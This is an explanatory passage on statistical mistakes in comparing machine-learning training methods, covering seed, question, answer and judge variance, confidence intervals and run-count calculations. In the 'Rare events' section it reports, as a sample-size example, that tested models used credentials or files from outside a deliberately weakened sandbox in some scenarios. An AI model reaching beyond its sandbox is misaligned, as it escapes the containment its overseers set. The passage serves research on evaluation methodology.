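# Statistical mistakes in comparisons of machine-learning training methods

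## What a comparison of two training methods estimates

A training method is a procedure that turns data and a starting model into a trained model. Methods can differ in the examples they use, the rule for adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or the reward that guides the adjustment. To learn which of two methods works better, researchers usually train a model with each, test both models on the same questions and compare the percentages of correct answers. The existing method in such a comparison is called the baseline. One complete execution of a method is a training run. Runs can be expensive, so many published comparisons use one or three per method.

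Suppose that method A, the baseline, produces a model that answers 350 of 500 test questions correctly (70%), and method B produces a model that answers 360 of the same 500 correctly (72%). B's model answered ten more of these questions correctly than A's did. But the claim that method B is better than method A also covers models not yet trained and questions not yet asked, so the two scores give only an estimate of how the methods compare.

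### Finished models and training methods

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, builds on a taxonomy that Thomas Dietterich published in 1998 and separates three questions that a comparison might be meant to settle:

- Which of two predictors, that is, finished models, is better on one task?
- Which of two learning algorithms (Williams's term for training methods) is better on one task?
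- Which of two learning algorithms is better across many tasks?

One of Williams's examples is software that detects malaria parasites in images of red blood cells. A clinic choosing between two finished classifiers needs a comparison of those two predictors. If the clinic plans to retrain the classifier on its own images, it needs a comparison of the training methods instead, because it will never use the models that the researchers tested. Someone who proposes a general-purpose method makes a claim about many tasks, and one benchmark is a sample of only one task.

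The three questions call for different experiments because they differ in which factors are random. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the experimenter is interested in its particular values, and random if its values are drawn from a larger pool to which the experimenter wants to generalize. In a comparison of finished models, the two models are fixed and the test items are random. In a comparison of training methods, only the methods are fixed. The training data and the random choices made during training are also random factors, so each finished model is a single draw from all the models its method could have produced.

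This is why a comparison of methods needs several training runs of each. An experimenter can learn how much a random factor matters only by sampling it more than once. With one run each, the gap between 70% and 72% could come from the methods, from luck in the two runs, or from both, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the two scores. Adding test questions does not solve this, because even a million questions would only measure these two models almost exactly, and the experimenter would still have one run of each method.

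In Williams's ideal design, researchers train both methods on each of several independent training sets from the same source. There is rarely enough real data for that, so a common compromise is to keep the same data and change only the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how misleading comparisons of single runs can be. They trained one neural network for labelling text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the sequence of random numbers. They labelled half of the models as one approach and half as another, although the two approaches were identical. They then paired models from the two halves and used a standard test to check whether the gap in each pair was larger than the choice of test sentences would explain. The test should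 find such a gap between identical methods in at most 5% of cases, but it found one in 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task.

The test was sound. In many of the pairs, one model really was better than the other, because its training run had gone better. The error is to attribute the model's quality to the training method. Reimers and Gurevych found the same error in a 2017 contest in judging sentence similarity, whose organisers had concluded that the winning team's model was "the best overall system".

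The problem persists in larger models. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on its own answers and counted how many test problems the model lost for each one it gained. For the same method, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the training seed, so the seed determined whether the model gained more problems than it lost.

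### Where the randomness in a score comes from

The training seed typically sets the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data. In some cases it determines the outcome completely. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) describes six small networks for a grid-world game that were bit-for-bit identical when retrained with their original seeds. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, warns against relying on this because some software gives different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

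The effect of a new seed on the score varies widely. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used three seeds of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The standard deviation of the scores (SD, the typical distance of single results from their average) was between 0.9 and 1.6 points on each of four benchmarks. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, reports an SD of 2.0 points, also over three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran the same recipe three times to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes that were smaller than this spread.

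The choice of test questions adds another kind of uncertainty, because a benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have written. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, A's count would typically change by about five on another equally good set of 100 questions, so B's lead of two is weak evidence that B is better. For a single score near 50% on 500 questions, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4.4 percentage points.

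Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one finished model can score differently on two passes through the same test. The evaluation seed fixes these choices. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) re-scored finished models under three evaluation seeds, averaging 32 answers per question each time, and the scores still had SDs of 0.2 to 1.2 points, with the larger values on a test of only 30 questions. Having the model always pick its most probable next word reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the same 200 mathematics problems twice in this way, with no training in between, 15 verdicts changed, mostly because the server was processing many requests at once. Repeated passes over one finished model measure only this noise, so five evaluation seeds are not a substitute for five training runs.

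When answers are free text, the grader (or "judge") is often another language model, which adds noise to the scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in such a judge's scores to differences between its repeated gradings of the same question. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the scores three judges gave the same answer varied two to four times as much as a single judge's scores did over ten repeated gradings.

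The last source is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is. Researchers search for good settings by trial, and the outcome depends partly on chance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated whole searches with everything else unchanged and found that the final scores varied about as much, on average, as they did with different initial weights. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best result.

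Researchers disagree about which of these sources a comparison should average over. Williams averages over the initial weights and assumes that each method already has good hyperparameters. Bethard treats the seed as one more hyperparameter, which should be tuned when comparing the best models two methods can produce. To compare the methods in general, Bethard would vary all the hyperparameters, because changing the seed alone yields "a small biased slice" of what a method can do. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard read, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed.

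Bethard is right that a spread over seeds leaves out part of the uncertainty, but the case for tuning the seed is weaker. Bethard concedes that there is no intuitive reason why one seed should beat another. A user with new data can copy a learning rate from a paper, but has no reason to expect that a seed that scored well before will do so again. For a claim that B is the better method, the natural quantity to estimate is therefore the difference between the average scores of A and B over many possible runs and many possible test items.

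### Basic statistics

The three Greek scores, 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, are enough to define most of the terms. Their mean is 73.8. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, but with the sum divided by one less than the number of scores, because the mean comes from the same data: (2.4² + 5.1² + 2.6²) / 2 ≈ 19.3. The SD is the square root of the variance, 4.4 points.

The standard error (SE) is the typical error of an average. For n independent results it is the SD divided by √n, here 4.4 / √3 ≈ 2.5 points. Adding runs shrinks the SE, which halves when the number of runs quadruples, but leaves the SD roughly the same because the SD measures the spread of individual runs.

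A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, it contains the true value 95% of the time. With many results, it extends about two SEs to either side of the mean. With only three, it extends 4.3 SEs, because three results give an imprecise estimate of the SD. The Greek model's interval therefore runs from about 63% to 85%.

Intervals of this kind assume that results follow a bell curve around their mean, which results from training runs do not always do. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a small model by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with four seeds. Two runs collapsed to 7.7% and the other two reached 43% to 47%, so no run scored near the mean of 26.4%.

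Suppose two finished models disagree on ten questions, and one of them is right on nine of the ten. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and a split of nine to one or wider, in either direction, would have a probability of 22/1024, about 2%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference. Williams, citing the American Statistical Association, warns against misreading the p-value as the probability that there is no true difference.

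By convention, researchers call a result with p below 0.05 statistically significant. A false positive is a significant result where no true difference exists, and a sound test with this threshold produces one in about 5% of comparisons between equally good methods. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a true difference of a given size. If one method truly has a two-point advantage and an experiment has 80% power to detect it, then on average eight in ten repetitions of the experiment will find it.

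### Scores as vectors

Each of these comparisons is a weighted sum of scores. If x = (x₁, x₂, …) is the vector of scores and w is the vector of weights, the weighted sum is their dot product, w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … For the average of the Greek scores, the weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For the difference between two methods A and B that score 70 and 72, x is (70, 72) and the weights are (−1, 1), which gives 2. If each method had three runs, x would have six entries, and the difference between the two averages would have weights of −1/3 for A's runs and 1/3 for B's.

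The same calculation works for individual test questions. Each of the 500 questions gets a 1 if only B's model got it right, a −1 if only A's did, and a 0 if both or neither did. Multiplying each value by 1/500 and adding the results gives the two-point difference. This is a paired comparison because it uses the difference between the models on each question. A question that is too hard for both models therefore adds nothing to the gap.

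The weights also determine how much of the noise in single scores carries over to the result. If the scores are independent, so that knowing one does not help to predict another, the variance of the weighted sum is the sum of each score's variance times its squared weight. (Scores that move together also need a covariance term.) In an average of n runs, each score has weight 1/n, so the variance is n × (1/n)² × SD² = SD²/n, and its square root is the SE, SD/√n.

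Suppose that retraining method A or B with a new seed moves its score with an SD of 1.5 points, which is within the range that the LoRA runs showed. Each method has had one run. With weights of −1 and 1, the variance of the difference is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, so its SD is about 2.1 points, slightly more than the two-point gap itself. This SD includes only the variation from retraining, not the variation from sampling the 500 questions. We can't yet tell from these scores whether B is better than A.

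## Error bars that leave out part of the variation

Retraining alone gave the gap between A and B an SD of about 2.1 points. The 500 questions are also a sample, and so are the models' answers if the models choose their words partly at random. Researchers usually express the uncertainty of a score as an error bar, a range such as 70 ± 2. An error bar can include only the variation that showed up in the experiment, so it can be calculated correctly and still be far too narrow for the claim based on it. Splitting the variance of a score into parts makes it easier to see which ones are missing from the error bar.

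### Runs, questions and answers

Suppose that researchers train a method R times, test all R models on the same n questions, and have each model answer each question K times. The average score can be off because these runs went unusually well, because these questions are unusually easy, or because the models happened to give unusually good answers (or the reverse of any of these). If these kinds of luck are independent, the variance of the average is

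run-to-run variance / R + item variance / n + answer variance / (R × n × K)

Run-to-run variance here means the variance of a model's underlying accuracy between training runs. Item variance is the variance in difficulty between questions, and answer variance is the variance between one model's repeated answers to the same question. Each term follows the SD²/n rule, where n is the number of independent draws. The item term has no R in its denominator because every run is tested on the same questions, so a test that is too easy is too easy for all of them. A fuller formula would add a term for differences between runs in which questions they do well on, and this term shrinks as the number of runs or questions grows.

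Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the item and answer parts for a convenient case. Let x be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, and suppose that x takes all values from 0 to 1 equally often across questions. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the item variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. A right-or-wrong answer with probability x of being right has variance x(1 − x), and the average of that over all questions is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. One answer per question therefore gives a variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 for each question. With K answers per question, only the 1/6 shrinks, and the variance becomes 1/12 + 1/(6K). Dividing by 1/4 gives the share that remains:

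(1 + 2/K) / 3

Compared with one answer per question, two answers leave 67% of the variance, four leave 50%, and ten leave 40%. The variance never falls below a third of its original size, so the SE never falls below 58%. On real tests, these minimums depend on how difficulty varies across questions. If every question were equally hard, the item variance would be zero and a repeated answer would reduce the variance as much as a new question. Repeated answers would not reduce the variance at all if the model always solved some questions and always failed the others.

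The table applies the formula to Miller's case, with a 500-question test and an underlying accuracy whose SD between runs is 1.5 points, as for methods A and B. The parts of the variance are in squared percentage points. Each of the last three designs uses 5,000 answers.

| Design | Run part | Item part | Answer part | SE in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 500 questions, 1 answer each | 2.25 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.7 |
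| 1 run, 500 questions, 10 answers each | 2.25 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 1 run, 5,000 questions, 1 answer each | 2.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 10 runs, 500 questions, 1 answer each | 0.23 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Sampling ten answers per question takes as much grading as asking ten times as many questions, but it reduces only the uncertainty from variation between answers. Ten training runs reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs and between answers, but researchers must also pay for nine more runs.

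How researchers compute an error bar determines which parts of the variation it includes. If they rescore one model under several evaluation seeds, the spread of the scores contains only the answer part. If they evaluate one model once and compute the SE from the spread of right and wrong answers over the questions, the SE contains the item and answer parts but not the run part. If they retrain the method under several training seeds and test every model on the same questions, the spread of the scores contains the run and answer parts but not the item part.

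Retraining contributes a variance of 4.5 to the gap between methods A and B. Testing each model once on 500 questions adds about 4.2 for the model that scores 70% and 4.0 for the one that scores 72%. The total is 12.7, so the SE of the two-point gap is about 3.6 points. This is somewhat too high because both models answered the same questions, so the variation they share from the choice of questions cancels in the difference.

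Researchers sometimes try to remove the answer part by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Miller advises against this unless the model at temperature zero is what the researchers want to study. On a true-or-false test with one-word answers, a question that the model used to get right 70% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one that it always gets wrong. In the uniform case, the answer variance disappears, but the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one pass stays the same, and averaging more answers can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If x is uniform between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability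 that it assigns to the correct option, which gives x directly and leaves only the item part.

### Small test sets

For one pass of right-or-wrong answers, the SE of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). It includes both the item and answer parts of the variation. A score of 70% on 500 questions has an SE of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A score of 29% on 30 questions has an SE of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 30) = 0.083, or 8.3 points. Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, so this SE is about two and a half questions either way. Reducing it to 2.0 points would take more than 500 similar questions.

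The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 SEs to either side, which gives 66% to 74% for the larger test and 13% to 45% for the smaller one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes the average of many independent answers well. This normal approximation is inaccurate when there are few questions or the true rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Suppose a model makes a certain error in 5% of cases and the test has 30 cases. The probability of seeing no errors is 0.95³⁰, about 21%. When that happens, the estimated rate is 0%, the formula gives an SE of zero, and the interval is a single point that excludes the true rate. A "95%" interval computed this way therefore contains the true rate at most 79% of the time. With one error in 30, the formula gives a range from −3% to 10%, whose lower end is impossible and whose upper end is too low. The Wilson interval avoids these problems by including the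 true rates under which the observed count would be unsurprising, using a separate SE for each candidate rate. For one error in 30, it runs from 0.6% to 17%.

If an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their base model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 questions. If the true rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.3%. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.3%.

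Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find out which methods work on tests of fewer than 100 items, and warns against two common ones, the normal approximation and the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the original results and measures how much the average varies. Miller considers it unnecessary on large tests, where the normal approximation gives the same answer. On small tests, both methods can show no variation when every result is a success. For example, resampling 30 successes out of 30 always gives 30 successes. Arawjo's own software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

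### Rare events

A large test can also be too small if it counts a rare event. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Both models are finished, so run-to-run variance does not affect the comparison.

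With 1,000 scenarios per model, these rates would mean 31 events against 33. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, here between five and six, so a difference of two events says almost nothing. To find how many scenarios would be enough, let d be the true difference between the rates. An experiment has 80% power at the usual 5% threshold when d is 2.8 times its SE. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power.) The SE is the square root of (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / n = 0.062 / n. Setting 0.002 equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

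n = 2.8² × 0.062 / 0.002² ≈ 121,000 scenarios per model.

The required number of scenarios grows with the inverse square of the difference, so large gaps need far fewer. The earlier Claude Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and a few dozen scenarios per model are enough to distinguish that rate from 3%. Pogorelec also reports a bug-finding test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. The SE of that 8.3-point difference is about 1.2 points, even without accounting for the fact that both models were tested on the same vulnerabilities, so the difference is about seven SEs from zero.

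### Ten passes over the same thirty questions

In 2025 many research groups reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had improved small language models at mathematics. The groups used different software and sampling temperatures, and some scored one answer per question while others averaged 64. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the published models under the same conditions, with ten evaluation seeds on three short competition tests and three seeds on three longer benchmarks. One of the short tests is AIME'24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students.

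Several of the models started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Hochlehnert and colleagues report the mean and SD of the ten scores, and the other columns follow from these. The SE is the SD divided by √10, and the 95% interval extends 2.26 SEs to either side, the multiple for ten results. The SE of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared SEs, and t is the difference divided by its SE. With ten scores on each side, a t above about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level.

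| Model | AIME'24 score, mean ± SD | SE | 95% interval | Gain over R1-Distill (SE) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 1.5 | 25.3 to 32.1 | | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.4 | 25.8 to 36.8 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 1.7 | 30.8 to 38.6 | 6.0 (2.3) | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 1.4 | 33.2 to 39.4 | 7.6 (2.0) | 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 2.1 | 32.3 to 41.7 | 8.3 (2.6) | 3.2 |

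The SD bars of Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR both overlap those of R1-Distill, but Open-RS2's gain is smaller than its SE, while DeepScaleR's is more than three times its SE. Overlap does not distinguish these cases because extra passes do not shrink an SD. After a thousand passes, the bars would still overlap, even though the averages would be known almost exactly.

Confidence intervals are a better guide, because two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference. DeepScaleR's interval lies just above R1-Distill's, so those two differ significantly. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. STILL-3's interval overlaps R1-Distill's, yet its t is 2.6. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two separate SEs, which here gives 3.2, while the SE of the difference is only 2.3. A reliable comparison uses the confidence interval of the difference itself.

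Hochlehnert and colleagues partly make this mistake themselves. They plot the newer models' gains against the spread of R1-Distill's single passes, note that the gains lie entirely inside it, and take this as a sign that the new methods do not significantly outperform the original model. They are right about Open-RS2, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. But they name DeepScaleR as the only method with robust gains over R1-Distill, although FastCuRL's gains are nearly as well supported, with a t-statistic of 3.7 on AIME'24 and 2.3 on the 30 problems of AIME'25. The evidence for STILL-3 is weaker, with a t-statistic of only 0.7 on AIME'25.

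The paper's text also gives the SD across evaluation seeds as 5 to 15 points, but these figures are almost certainly ranges, the distance from the lowest to the highest score in 20 passes. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent, the SD of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and it reaches that limit only if every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The largest SD in the paper's table is 9.0. The range of 20 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.7 SDs, so a range of 15 points corresponds to an SD of about 4, which is consistent with the table.

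All the SEs in the table are for the same 30 problems, because only the evaluation seed changed between passes. They leave out the variation from the choice of problems, which can be estimated using the formula for a single pass. R1-Distill's score of 28.7% on 30 problems has an SE of 8.3 points, so the variance of a single pass is 68 squared points. The variance among the ten passes, which is the answer part, is 4.8² = 23. The remaining 45 or so is the item part, which corresponds to an SE of 6.7 points. Averaging ten passes reduces the answer part to 2.3, so the SE of the score as an estimate of how well R1-Distill solves problems of this kind falls from 8.3 to √(45 + 2.3) = 6.9 points. The table's SE of 1.5 points is right only for these 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks, which is good advice for reducing the answer part,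 but most of the uncertainty is in the item part.

The omission matters less in a comparison, because all the models faced the same problems and some of the variation from the choice of problems cancels out. How much cancels depends on the results for each question. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.0 points on AIME'25 (t = 3.7) is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one lucky set of problems.

Some differences do not average out over repeated passes. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors, and one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. The SD of ten passes on one machine at one temperature includes neither effect.

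The table also contains only one finished model per method. Its t of 3.2 is evidence that the DeepScaleR model beats the R1-Distill model, but the same method could have produced a worse model with another training seed. The gain of 8.3 points would drop below two SEs if the SE rose above 4.15. Variation between passes already gives an SE of 2.6, so the evidence for the method would no longer be significant if retraining DeepScaleR moved its score on this test with an SD above √(4.15² − 2.6²) ≈ 3.2 points. R1-Distill is the common starting point, so it doesn't need to be retrained.

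### Retraining one recipe

An SD of that size is plausible. The three Greek scores from the previous section, 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, had an SD of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points. The models answered at temperature zero, so retraining was the only other source of variation. The three scores span 7.7 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training variation is roughly twice as large as the error that papers usually report.

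Comparing a range with a margin of error is slightly imprecise, and the imbalance is larger when both sources of variation are expressed as standard deviations. If ±3.4 points is a 95% margin, the standard error from sampling questions is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation from retraining is about two and a half times that. The variance is 3 squared points from the questions and 19 from retraining, so an infinitely long test would remove only 13% of the variance of a single run's score.

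Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the SD from their three runs, and even its lower end is above 1.7. The interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but these scores look more like the result of an occasional failure. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and the score on logic questions was 36, compared with about 55. Other properties varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning typically took between 132 and 152 words. A method can have a large run-to-run variance on one measure and a small one on another, so researchers have to estimate it for the measure they report.

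The extra training run led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. One was that choosing training examples by the quality of their reasoning helps. Models trained on the 15,607 best-rated examples scored 69.5%, and models trained on the same number drawn at random scored 69.0%. The researchers had predicted a gain of more than 2 points, and the half-point gap is much smaller than the variation from retraining. The one accuracy effect they kept, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, rests on 15 separately trained models.

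### The grading model and its prompt

When another language model grades the answers, the experimenters choose which model to use as the judge and how to word its instructions. An error bar computed from one judge with one prompt leaves out the variation that comes from these choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied both. Messing took 141 answers from four language models on AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether answers are safe, and had three judges grade them repeatedly under five wordings of the grading prompt. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average score among its sources.

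Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular answers for another 16.7%. Differences between questions contributed 20.8%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% through its interaction with the judge, which means that rewording the prompt moved different judges' scores in different directions. Repeating the same grading contributed less than 0.5%. Error bars that left out all this variation were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones on this benchmark and a second one about political ideology.

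The usual standard error (SE) understates the uncertainty more as the test grows. Suppose scores vary between judges with an SD of 3 points, and a model scores 70% with one judge. On 100 questions the usual SE is 4.6 points, and including the variation between judges raises it only to 5.5. On 2,000 questions the usual SE is 1.0 point and the full one is 3.2, because adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between judges. Messing found the same pattern in simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. With 100 matches the usual 95% intervals covered the target value about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they covered it only 78% of the time.

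Adding judges is the cheapest remedy in such cases. On the safety benchmark, Messing calculates that three judges and three prompts would halve the SE at nine times the original cost. Running all five prompts and eight repetitions with the three judges would cost 120 times as much and reduce it by only another 5%. These proportions do not hold for every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so it needs no judge, differences between questions made up 80% of the variance and prompt wording under 3%. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt because it did not specify a letter answer, and many answers were cut off as a result. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. The share due to prompt wording therefore depends on which prompts are considered reasonable alternatives.

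Messing also re-examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Its error bars come only from reruns, as in the table of ten passes above. The published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), the wider intervals separated none. Messing recommends reading rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

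There is reason to discount the 43.8% when comparing two methods, because it is a share of the variance of a single average score. If the same strict judge takes 5 points off the scores of both methods' models, the difference between them stays the same. The difference changes if the judge favours one method, and Messing's analysis does not separate out that part of the variance.

Arawjo lists biases that could have this effect, such as a preference for longer or more confident answers. Suppose B's models write longer answers than A's that are no better, and the judge gives them 3 extra points for the length. With 500 questions, the SE of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the spurious gain is only about one SE from zero. With 5,000 questions, the SE is about 0.9 and the gain is highly significant. Having the same judge grade the answers repeatedly would make the gain look even more certain.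 A judge can have such a bias even if it agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most frequent when agreement was "almost perfect".

To correct for this, researchers need a sample of answers that people have graded as well. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, uses this sample to estimate the error in the judge's scores and adjusts both the difference and its interval. The sample has to include answers from both methods, because a sample of only A's answers can't reveal a bias that favours B's.

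## Too few training runs to detect the difference

More training runs average out luck in training, though they cannot correct a judge's bias. Researchers can estimate how many runs they need before they start, based on how large the difference between the methods is relative to the spread between runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train each of two methods n times, and each method's scores vary between runs with an SD of σ. Each method's average score then has a variance of σ²/n. These variances add, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and an SE of σ√(2/n).

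A difference is significant at the 5% threshold if it exceeds 1.96 SEs. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 SEs, the experiment would reach significance only half the time, because the measured difference lands below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 SEs, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its centre. The true difference d must therefore be

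d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

If scores from methods A and B each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and B's true advantage is 2 points, then n = 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 ≈ 8.8, so each method needs nine runs. The formula treats σ as known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same runs, which raises the number to ten. A 4-point advantage would take about four runs per method and a 1-point advantage about 36, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

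The σ in the formula is the SD of the measured scores, which includes noise from the models' answers, whereas the 1.5 points cover only variation in the models' underlying accuracy. If each model answers each of 500 questions once, answer noise adds about 3.3 squared points to the variance in Miller's uniform case, and the formula then gives 22 runs per method. With ten answers per question, it adds only 0.33, and about ten runs are enough again. Generating the extra answers takes far less compute than training another dozen models per method.

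Adding runs of only the baseline helps only a little. With one run of B and fifty runs of A, the variance of the difference is σ² + σ²/50. The SE of the difference is still slightly above 1.5 points, so a 2-point gain is only 1.3 SEs from zero.

### A variance budget for reinforcement learning

Verma's book about reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors uses the same formula as a "variance budget" for language models. With an SD of 5 points, which Verma says was measured between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma concludes that almost nobody's 2-point gains are defensible and that most of those in Verma's own earlier work aren't either.

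The formula is right, but the 5 points probably do not measure how much scores vary between training runs. An appendix to the book lists the SDs of eight models' scores on the 30 problems of AIME'24, from two to four seeds each. The SDs range from 2.7 to 11.7 points and average 5.5. Two of the eight models are base models that Verma did not train. Their scores can vary only because the models answer differently each time they are tested, so at least their seeds must be evaluation seeds.

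In another example, Verma writes that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit number format during training, instead of a 16-bit one, cut the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. The appendix gives SDs of 8.5 points for the 16-bit model and 2.9 for the 4-bit model, and with a gap of 4.5 points the formula gives exactly 56 and 7. This budget therefore also seems to count repeated tests of finished models, although Verma warns that only the spread across independent runs supports a seed count.

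Answer noise on 30 problems is easy to reduce, since averaging ten passes per model would shrink an SD of 5 points to 1.6. The variation from retraining would remain, and it can't be estimated from the AIME'24 scores. Detecting a 2-point gain would take nine runs per method if the SD from retraining were 1.5 points, as for A and B, and 76 if it were 4.4, as in the three Greek runs.

The comparison of number formats also rests on too few seeds. The variance of the 16-bit model's scores was 8.6 times that of the 4-bit model's, but with four scores each, the ratio would have to exceed about 15 to be significant. Verma retracted a claim based on a single seed, on which the 16-bit model beat the 4-bit one by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30. Over four seeds, the 4-bit model was ahead by 2.5 points, about half a standard error.

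Verma is right to distrust small gains from single runs, but the seed counts do not apply to other experiments. Researchers have to recalculate them using the SD of their own method on their own test. Verma also treats small experiments inconsistently, rating a 5-point gain over three seeds as only "suggestive" in the guide to reading results but calling the same gain defensible in the caption beneath it. If the SD is 5 points, three runs per method would detect a true 5-point gain about one time in six.

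### What three runs can show

Three runs give a poor estimate of the SD. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD, based on the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, runs from about half the estimate to 6.3 times the estimate. In 22% of experiments with three runs, the estimate is less than half the true SD.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (SD), so they are a weak basis for deciding how many runs a comparison needs. If a three-run pilot shows an SD of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain could take from three to about 350 runs per method.

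Researchers can pool the two methods' SDs by averaging the variances and taking the square root. With three runs of each method, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the pooled estimate. When the estimate is too small, the t-statistic is too large, so the 5% threshold is 2.78 instead of the large-sample value of 1.96. Researchers who use 1.96 will find a significant difference between identical methods in 12% of comparisons.

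The table applies this to A and B, with a true gain of 2 points and an SD of 1.5. The third column assumes that the SD estimated from the runs equals the true SD.

| Runs per method | Threshold for t | Smallest significant gain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 6.5 points | 13% |
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.4 points | 24% |
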